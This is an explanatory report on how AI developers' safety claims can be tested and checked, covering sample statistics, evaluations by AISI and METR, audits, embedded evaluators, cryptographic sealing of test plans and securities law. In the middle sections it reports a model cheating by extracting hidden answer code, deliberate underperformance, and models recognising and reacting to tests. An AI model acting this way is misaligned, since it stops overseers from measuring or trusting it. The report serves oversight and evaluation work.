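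The developer might combine the two runs and report four successes in 30, or 13%. This looks more reassuring, because a true rate of 10% would produce at least four successes in 30 about 35% of the time. But the combined figure includes a run whose prompt may have been too weak to bring out the model's ability. The change of prompt may also have made no difference. If so, all four successes would still have fallen in the second run about 18% of the time.

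A cautious scientist would run more exercises before announcing that the claim was false. But someone deciding whether to rely on the claim could reasonably want to know about the second run now. Under American securities law, a fact can be material without being statistically significant.

### What some real tests ruled out

The phrase "no significant difference" can hide the same kind of uncertainty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

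The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

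The trial was large enough to detect the difference the researchers had expected, between completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and the completion rate without AI was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

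Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

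Whether the trial refutes a claim depends on how large an effect the claim describes. The trial cannot support "AI gives novices no help", but it is strong evidence against a rise of 30 percentage points (the figure in the STREAM reporting standard's worked example) in completing the whole sequence. Even the top of the interval is 2.62 times 6.6%, or about 17%, a rise of about 11 points. This applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more skilled users might do better.

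A small sample is less of a problem when the claim is that a model cannot do something at all. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first model to do so. One success would have been enough to refute a claim that no AI model could complete it.

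The success rate is much less certain. AISI published no interval for it, but the exact 95% interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%. If Model M had produced this result, it would not quite have refuted the claim about Model M, because a true rate of 10% would give three or more successes in ten attempts about 7% of the time.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before it. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The statement "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would therefore have been false of the newer version. The improvement on The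 Last Ones, from three successes to six, is weaker evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in their 20 combined attempts, the newer one would have had at least six of those successes about 18% of the time.

More attempts would not have solved the problem that METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, encountered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled human. In some tasks, Sol cheated. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

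| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Some of the uncertainty predated Sol. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because that model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures to set an upper limit.

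Suppose OpenAI had claimed that Sol's time horizon was below 50 hours. METR's standard method would support the claim, but counting cheating as success would contradict it. One advantage of the standard method is that METR adopted it before seeing Sol's results. It measures whether a model can do the work as intended, which is a sensible measure of software engineering skill. For a claim about attacks, counting cheating as success may be more relevant, as with the exposed key in OpenAI's Cyber Range. But finding an answer in a hidden file does not show that Sol can do 270 hours of work.

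METR nevertheless judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An outsider who wanted to refute that judgment would have to challenge this evidence, because challenging the 11.3-hour estimate would achieve little.

An estimate can also fall close to the threshold. METR later studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold is a doubling of the pace, that range is too wide to show whether it was reached.

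### Explaining away a contrary result

Suppose an outside tester runs all 100 exercises and reports that Model M completed 30. A true rate of 10% would almost never produce so many successes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The developer could still defend its claim by blaming something else about the test.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because any prediction also relies on assumptions about the equipment and conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a broader version of the argument in 1951, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The prediction that Model M will have fewer than ten successes depends on the claim, but it also assumes that the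 tester used the stated tools, that the model did not behave differently because of the test, that it had not seen the exercises before, and that it was the version named in the claim.

Blaming an assumption for a bad result can be reasonable. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar problem with Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. The first explanation succeeded because it led to a new prediction that turned out to be true. A developer's explanation for a bad result should have to meet the same requirement.

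#### Elicitation

The developer might reply that the outside tester used better software or gave the model hints. If the record excludes these, the reply is correct, because the result concerns a different claim. But Model M's record lists the tools and number of steps without mentioning prompts. The developer could therefore dismiss its own second run by saying the claim covered only the original prompt, while a critic could say it covered any prompt used with the stated tools, and both readings fit the record. A sentence such as "this claim covers any prompt", added before the run, would have settled the matter.

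Weak elicitation may have lowered the results of two of the real tests above. In AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A lower limit would have made it look less capable. In the biology trial, 40% of the people who had AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped with their practical work.

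Testers can assess elicitation by applying the same procedure to a model known to have the dangerous ability (a positive control). If the procedure rarely finds the ability there, failing to find it in Model M is weak evidence that Model M lacks it. Kaur adds that testers also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. The attack is then nine times as likely to fail on an acceptable model as on a dangerous one (90% versus 10%). If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail on an acceptable model (15% versus 10%), so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is acceptable. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

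#### Evaluation awareness

A developer might accept that Model M attacked the simulated networks but say that it did so only because it recognised a harmless exercise. Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model would give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the older ones.

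These figures depend partly on the method. A set of questions that worked well with one model could work poorly with another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each. They also found that transcripts of real use looked more or less like tests depending on which model had written them. This effect was large enough to change the ranking of the models, and they partly corrected for it. More importantly, they measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, and a model might have this ability but never use it during a test.

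Evidence from 2025 suggests that some models reason unprompted about whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites work by Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, the covert pursuit of goals a model's users had not given it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), summarising related findings, reports that the model often identified the purpose of such tests too. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

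A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a safety claim only if it changes the result. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that it can, since altering the internal signals associated with test recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of ability, it might also deliberately underperform, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to. Researchers call this sandbagging, and evaluators cannot tell it from a lack of ability by the score alone.

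Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the claims on both sides of a dispute impossible to refute. A developer can dismiss dangerous behaviour as a reaction to an artificial test, and a critic can dismiss every low score as concealment. Either explanation becomes testable if the person offering it predicts the results of further tests. For example, if a model attacked simulated networks only because they looked artificial, its success rate should fall as testers make them more realistic. A critic who suspects concealment should also name a result that would count against it, such as scores that stay just as low after testers suppress the model's internal signals of test recognition.

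#### Test questions seen in training

If descriptions or solutions of the exercises were in Model M's training data, the developer could argue that the 30 successes showed memory instead of skill. New exercises of similar difficulty, on networks the model had not seen before, would test this explanation. A model that relied on memory should do much worse on them, so the explanation would fail if Model M did just as well.

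The developer can place a reserve set of exercises with an independent body before training ends. Kaur recommends that such bodies keep private test sets under controlled access. The reserve set should match the original in difficulty, or the developer could blame a change in the score on the difference in difficulty.

A success can be dangerous even if Model M memorised the solution, because a criminal could use a memorised attack that works against real networks. As written, the claim covers any completed exercise, however the model learned to complete it, so a memorised solution counts against the claim unless the developer excluded such solutions in advance.

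#### The tested and the released system

Finally, the developer might say that the outsider tested a different system. This can be a serious objection, since two versions of Mythos Preview with the same name gave different results on Cooling Tower. But by the same reasoning, the developer's own tests of an earlier version cannot establish a claim about the released model. METR avoided some of this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI gave it access to the final version as well as one without the usual restrictions.

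People may also use a released model in ways that differ from the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A clean result on such a set places no limit on the rate of harm in real use unless there is reason to think the set resembles real use. The comparison covered ordinary users, so a set of attack prompts might still closely match what attackers send.

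### Stating the conditions in advance

The developer can close off most of these replies by deciding, before anyone runs a test, what would count against its claim.

| Reply to a bad result | What to state in advance | How to check the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "The tester used a better set-up" | The tools and limits, and whether any prompt within them counts | Repeat the test within the stated limits |
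| "The model knew it was a test" | Whether success in a recognised test still counts | Make the exercises more realistic |
| "It had seen the exercises" | The end date of the training data, and whether memorised solutions count | Use the reserve set |
| "That was a different version" | The exact version, and whether the claim covers updates | Test the named version again |

Kaur proposes that developers also register the smallest rate of harm that their test should be able to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and which result will decide whether the claim holds. Registering the detectable rate for Model M would have exposed the weakness of the first test before it began, because ten attempts would miss a success rate of 10% about a third of the time.

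Conditions set in advance can be so narrow that no important result could show the claim to be false. A developer could specify a weak prompt and a limit of five steps, then truthfully report that its model completed nothing. An outside test with better tools would not refute that statement. However, readers could easily see how little the statement covered, and a critic could object to the conditions instead of the result.

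A registered plan can still be changed. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success in one of their laboratory tasks after the trial had ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original standard too demanding. They did so before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group. A developer could likewise have someone who has not seen the model's results decide whether to remove a faulty exercise.

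## How people outside the company can check a claim

Model M's developer has published ten failed attempts and withheld a later run in which the model completed four of 20 exercises. Readers of the claim cannot tell that the later run took place. Outsiders can check a safety claim in several ways, from reading a description of the methods to obtaining a mathematical proof of the score. Stronger checks generally require outsiders to take less on trust, but each has gaps, and some of the most secure would still miss the withheld run.

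### Published methods and released tests

When a developer publishes its methods, readers can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. For example, a reader who knows that Model M failed all ten of its attempts can calculate that its true success rate could be as high as 26%. But readers still have to trust that the developer described the attempts accurately and reported all of them.

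This kind of openness requires little except staff time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that documenting the safety claims in a scientific paper might take several hours. Companies still disclose little. The same researchers cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

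Releasing the test lets outsiders repeat it, at least on a model they can use. The claim about Model M concerns the model with its safeguards off, but the public can use only the online service, which has them on. If outsiders fail the exercises there, the safeguards may have stopped them. If they complete 30 of the 100 exercises, that is strong evidence against the claim, because removing the safeguards should not make the model worse at attacking networks. A released test can therefore do more to refute this claim than to confirm it. The drawback is that later models and attackers may learn the answers.

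### Dangerous tests and controlled review

Developers have a serious reason not to publish some tests. A realistic set of network-attack exercises with solutions could teach criminals or help them train their own model. Questions about how to fix a failed virus experiment carry a similar danger. Requiring a public test for every safety claim could therefore cause some of the harm that the tests are meant to prevent.

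Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that outsiders can examine dangerous material without publishing it. Medical ethics boards read confidential patient data, and computer-security teams study a software flaw before its details become public. On this view, the evidence need only be open to a qualified independent party.

A position paper written at the University of Oxford in May 2026 proposes rules for applying such review at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference. The rules would cover papers arguing that a highly capable model is below a threshold, adequately protected or fit for release. They would also cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as attacking computers autonomously, whatever the result.

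Such a paper would begin with a *claim inventory*. For each safety claim, it would list the material needed to check the claim and say how much of that material will be disclosed. It would also state the claim's scope: which version was tested, in what environment, with which tools and safeguards, and what remains uncertain. Each claim belongs to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
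|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the model version and instructions for repeating the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary with reasons for any redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
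| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim, and the reasons why the other tiers are impossible | Background only, never a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted tier follows a rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", under which a claim must be narrower if nobody outside the company can review its evidence. If Model M's developer refused to show its exercises even to a confidential panel, it could still report that its staff had run ten of them and the model had completed none, but it could not use that result to argue that the model completes fewer than 10%. Reviewers would also check the choice of tier, so authors could not claim secrecy just to avoid the work.

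The panel would have five to seven members, mainly independent academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and would begin with at most five papers in each conference cycle. Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours in total, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough to judge whether documented evidence supports a claim, but not to repeat a demanding test. In an invented example, the panel accepts a claim based on 2,400 prompts but warns that the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, that the testers had not given the model software for working autonomously, and that nobody had checked whether the model could tell it was being tested.

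The proposal would miss most of these claims, because companies make them in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the prestige of peer review to attract companies, but a company that dislikes the rules can publish elsewhere. Readers can still apply the rule themselves by giving little weight to a "below threshold" claim if no outsider has seen the evidence for it.

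Much about a model can remain hidden even after outsiders have tested it, as the partly redacted risk report for Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic relied heavily on its own methods to measure the model's abilities. Readers could learn from AISI's tests what the model did in a simulated network, but they could not use those tests to check whether the redacted passages supported Anthropic's overall judgment. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure that anyone can currently observe.

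Anthropic has given METR confidential access to the evidence behind other reports. In May 2026, METR reviewed a chapter on the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a pilot review in 2025, METR also interviewed key employees. When Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences.

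This kind of review can establish that the hidden text is consistent with the public conclusion. However, the developer writes the case and selects the evidence that the reviewer assesses. A reviewer of Model M would learn about the second run only if the developer volunteered it, or if the reviewer asked for a list of every run and received an honest answer.

### Evaluators who run their own tests

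An outside evaluator with access to the model can gather new evidence instead of relying on the developer's. If an evaluator runs all 100 exercises on Model M with the safeguards off, it needs at least 16 successes to refute the claim by the 5% standard. If the model's true success rate is 20%, the evaluator will see at least 16 successes about 87% of the time, so it would probably refute the claim even without knowing about the second run.

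*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts and tested a model once, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators retest them. An evaluator must also trust that the company has supplied the version it will release.

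An evaluator may need details of the model that the developer wants to keep secret, and the developer may need details of a test that the evaluator wants to keep out of future training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a "mutual privacy problem" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

With good access, outside experts may need only a few weeks to find weaknesses that bear directly on a company's claims about its safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar findings at OpenAI after three weeks' work by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation.

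### Auditors with access to internal records

An auditor can investigate whether the company reported its evidence honestly, which an evaluator's own tests do not show. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, and of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", including staff interviews and records of how the company uses its computers. Model M's second run would have left traces in such records. Unlike a court, a private auditor cannot force a company to hand them over, so the contract has to guarantee access.

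Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. This level is the best current practice, and METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first examples. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more internal information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An audit today could therefore find Model M's second run but could not guarantee that no such run existed.

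Audit findings also go out of date. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about version 1.0 of Model M would lapse if the developer replaced that version.

People who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organisations assess AI companies and could gain from wider auditing. The paper's description of current weaknesses is still credible, partly because it includes the weaknesses of organisations like these.

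#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the leading companies promised something closer to an audit by agreeing to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, usually for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with "employee-level" access for the evaluators.

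By 15 October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

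OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will stay for four months, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

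Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support him, since ordinary employees do not need approval to talk to their colleagues. Under such terms, an assessor might never meet the engineer who ran Model M's second test.

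#### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will make audits compulsory for some AI developers from 2028. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the audit rule covers frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

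The law is better suited to checking process claims than test results. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them (DLA Piper, 2026). If Model M's developer had promised in its framework to report every test run, an auditor could compare that promise with the company's records. If the framework did not mention reporting every test run, the developer might pass its audit without anyone checking whether the 10% claim was true.

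Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is only 0.2% of that revenue. Publicity may be a stronger incentive. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

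### Who pays and who can block publication

The Carahsoft summary also says that an Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for a supervisory body modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, and for research into other ways of paying for audits.

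Evaluators need companies' permission as well as money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but funding does not give it a right to enter a company. After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk that they would discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by its findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports this admission and a dispute over who would control future reports.

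Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

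Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need approval to publish. METR had a similar arrangement for its report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

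Letting a company veto an evaluator's report does more damage than letting it redact one. If the company can block the report, readers can learn almost nothing from the absence of bad news. A redacted report still gives them the evaluator's conclusion and, if the evaluator is free to object, a warning when important reasons are missing. Which power the company has depends on what its contract with the evaluator treats as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If test scores count as confidential, such a clause lets the company veto their publication.

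### Sealing the plan before the test

A developer can prove that it did not rewrite its test plan, without showing the plan to anyone beforehand. It does this with a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a different one. With a secure method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

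Model M's developer could have used a hash as follows:

1. On 28 August, it writes down its plan, including the threshold of 10%, the ten attempts, and the rule that any success blocks publication. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can identify the plan by calculating the hashes of likely versions.
2. It calculates the hash, which begins, say, 7c1e, and publishes it where it cannot change the date, such as in a newspaper.
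3. It runs the test on 1 September.
4. It publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can now calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

Suppose the developer later wants to raise its threshold to 25%, so that the 20% success rate in the second run falls below it. If it edits the plan and publishes the new version, the hash will no longer begin with 7c1e, and any reader can easily see that this is not the plan it sealed. The developer can also seal its results before publishing them, which makes later changes detectable but does not show that the original figures were true.

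The hash is no help with unreported runs. The developer can reveal the original plan, report the ten original failures and stay silent about the other 20 exercises, and the hashes will match perfectly. It could even run the sealed test repeatedly and report only the best result. A model with a true success rate of 20% fails all ten attempts about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If the developer secretly runs the test five times, the chance of at least one clean result is much higher:

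1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵ ≈ 0.43

A dishonest developer could seal several plans with different thresholds, then reveal the one that suits its results. A public register would prevent this if it numbered every sealed plan and required the developer to open them all. Someone outside the company has to count the test runs to catch unreported ones. An independent body could hold the exercises and release them only for recorded attempts, or an auditor could compare the sealed record with the company's computing logs.

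A hash of the model file can also show which version the developer tested, if a reviewer can compare it with the released file's hash. Vishwarupe and colleagues include such a hash in their example of a package for confidential reviewers.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Even with a sealed plan, outsiders have to trust the reported score. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could prove a score while keeping its model secret. Their method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private information used in it. Here, that information is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer fixes the weights, runs the model on a public set of questions, and produces a proof that those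 weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the test.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real models, but it takes a great deal of computation for large ones. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as still impractical for language models with tens of billions of parameters (weights). Model M's exercises would add to the difficulty because a complete proof would have to cover the simulated network, which responds to each of up to 500 steps, as well as the model.

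Special hardware offers a cheaper but weaker guarantee. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and then signs a statement of exactly what it ran. In principle, a developer could load its model and an evaluator could load its test without either seeing the other's material. Readers would have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design instead of the developer's word.

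Both techniques establish that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test, but not that the testers tried hard enough. Model M's developer could prove that version 1.0 failed its first ten exercises, and readers would still not know that a better prompt had produced four successes a week later.

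## Telling statements of fact from opinion and sales talk

An auditor might find the run in which Model M completed four of 20 exercises, but that run matters in court only if it contradicts something the developer said. Judges therefore start with the developer's statement and ask whether it could be false at all. They usually decide this early in the case, when the company files a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the judge allows a claim based on the statement to proceed, the company may still prove later that the statement was true.

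Most rulings on AI wording come from investor lawsuits under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5. Many of these suits allege "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. They concern products such as self-driving cars and lending software, but a judge would probably apply the same tests to a safety claim by an AI developer that sells shares.

### Puffery

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) gives the example of Align Technology, a dental aligner maker that called China a "great growth market" and its own performance there "tremendous". A federal appeals court treated both remarks as ordinary corporate optimism.

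The usual test for a statement of fact is whether anyone could check it objectively. In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, investors accused a software company of overstating its AI features and its prospects. The judge classed "We feel good about our ability to compete" as puffery because nobody can measure such a feeling against the facts.

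By this test, "Model M sets a new standard for responsible AI" is puffery. The claim that Model M completes fewer than 10% of a fixed set of exercises is not, because anyone with the model and the exercises could count the successes. "Model M has robust cyber safeguards" is harder to classify. A court would probably consider "robust" too vague on its own, but optimism can support a lawsuit if it concerns a specific part of the business that the speaker knows is doing badly. A chief executive would therefore risk a lawsuit by calling the safeguards "robust" just after engineers reported that attackers got past them in most attempts.

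Polek questions whether investors ignore optimistic talk about AI. She cites a study of annual reports which found that companies' shares made unusual gains after their first substantive disclosures about AI. However, this finding is about substantive disclosures, so it is compatible with the courts' assumption that investors discount empty praise.

### Opinions

Developers often put "we believe" before a safety claim, as xAI did when it rated Grok 4 Fast as low risk. The leading decision on such wording is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued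 Omnicare under section 11 of the Securities Act.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Its example was a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has released a sharper one, her statement is false, even if she doesn't know about it. If she says only that she believes her televisions have the highest resolution, her statement is still true, because she does believe it.

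A developer that writes "we believe Model M is safe to release" can still face liability by three routes.

The first is insincerity. The sentence asserts that the company holds the belief, so it is false if the company doesn't. If the executive who approved the release had called the model unsafe in a message, that would be strong evidence, although lawyers might argue about whose state of mind counts as the company's. A speaker who doesn't believe her own statement is not liable if it happens to be true.

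The second is a false statement of fact embedded in the opinion. The bare sentence about Model M contains no such statement, but the developer might write, "We believe Model M is safe to release because it has failed every network-attack exercise we have given it." The reason is a factual claim, and the four successes in the second run make it false. It would be true if it said only that the model failed all ten exercises on 1 September.

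The third is an omission about the basis for the opinion. A reasonable investor expects a company to have made a meaningful inquiry and its opinion to fit the information it has. In the Court's example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company need not disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, the company would not have to disclose the objection, even if the junior lawyer later proved right.

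An investor could argue that Model M's second run was much more serious than one junior lawyer's doubt, because it was twice as large as the published test, used better elicitation, and produced a success rate twice the threshold. The developer could reply that "safe to release" also depends on the safeguards, which protect the public service but were off during the test. That reply is reasonable for the broad claim about safety, but it would be a poor defence of "we believe Model M completes fewer than 10% of the exercises", because the second run is direct evidence about that figure.

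The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that a more specific opinion suggests a more detailed investigation. An executive who believes she has 1.3 million televisions in her warehouse has presumably had someone count them, whereas one who believes she has enough to meet demand may not have. A safety opinion that includes a number therefore gives readers reason to expect more testing behind it. The surrounding text matters too. If the developer had written beside its opinion that a later test with a better prompt gave a higher success rate, investors would have little basis for a complaint.

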